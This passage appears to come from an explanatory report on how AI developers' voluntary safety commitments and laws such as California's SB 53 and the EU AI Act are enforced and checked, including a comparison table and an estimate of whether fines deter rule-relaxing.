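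The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the audit is meaningful, particularly if each company writes its own standards. A company with lax standards could then pass its audit with practices that would fail a stricter company's audit.

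State and European laws have more force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why.

| Commitment or law | Who can enforce it | How outsiders could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Nobody directly, and Anthropic can revise it | Compare each version with the previous one and with the company's actions |
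| Pledges to embed evaluators | Nobody, unless the companies put them into contracts | Reports that evaluators can publish without company approval |
| White House accord | Nobody | Published audits against a common standard |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

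Even these penalties may be too small. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter a developer in the example above, which gains $2 billion a quarter by relaxing a rule. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. If regulators had a 50% chance of catching the violation, the expected fine would be $750 million, less than the gain from a single quarter.

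Voluntary promises may also have some legal effect. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission has previously treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. A company that publicly promised outside audits and didn't have them done might face a similar case. That risk also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

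Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the voluntary accord into binding regulation. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. Its tasks include considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Making developers pay for the damage their agents cause would reduce what they gain by relaxing a rule, if courts could trace the damage to them.
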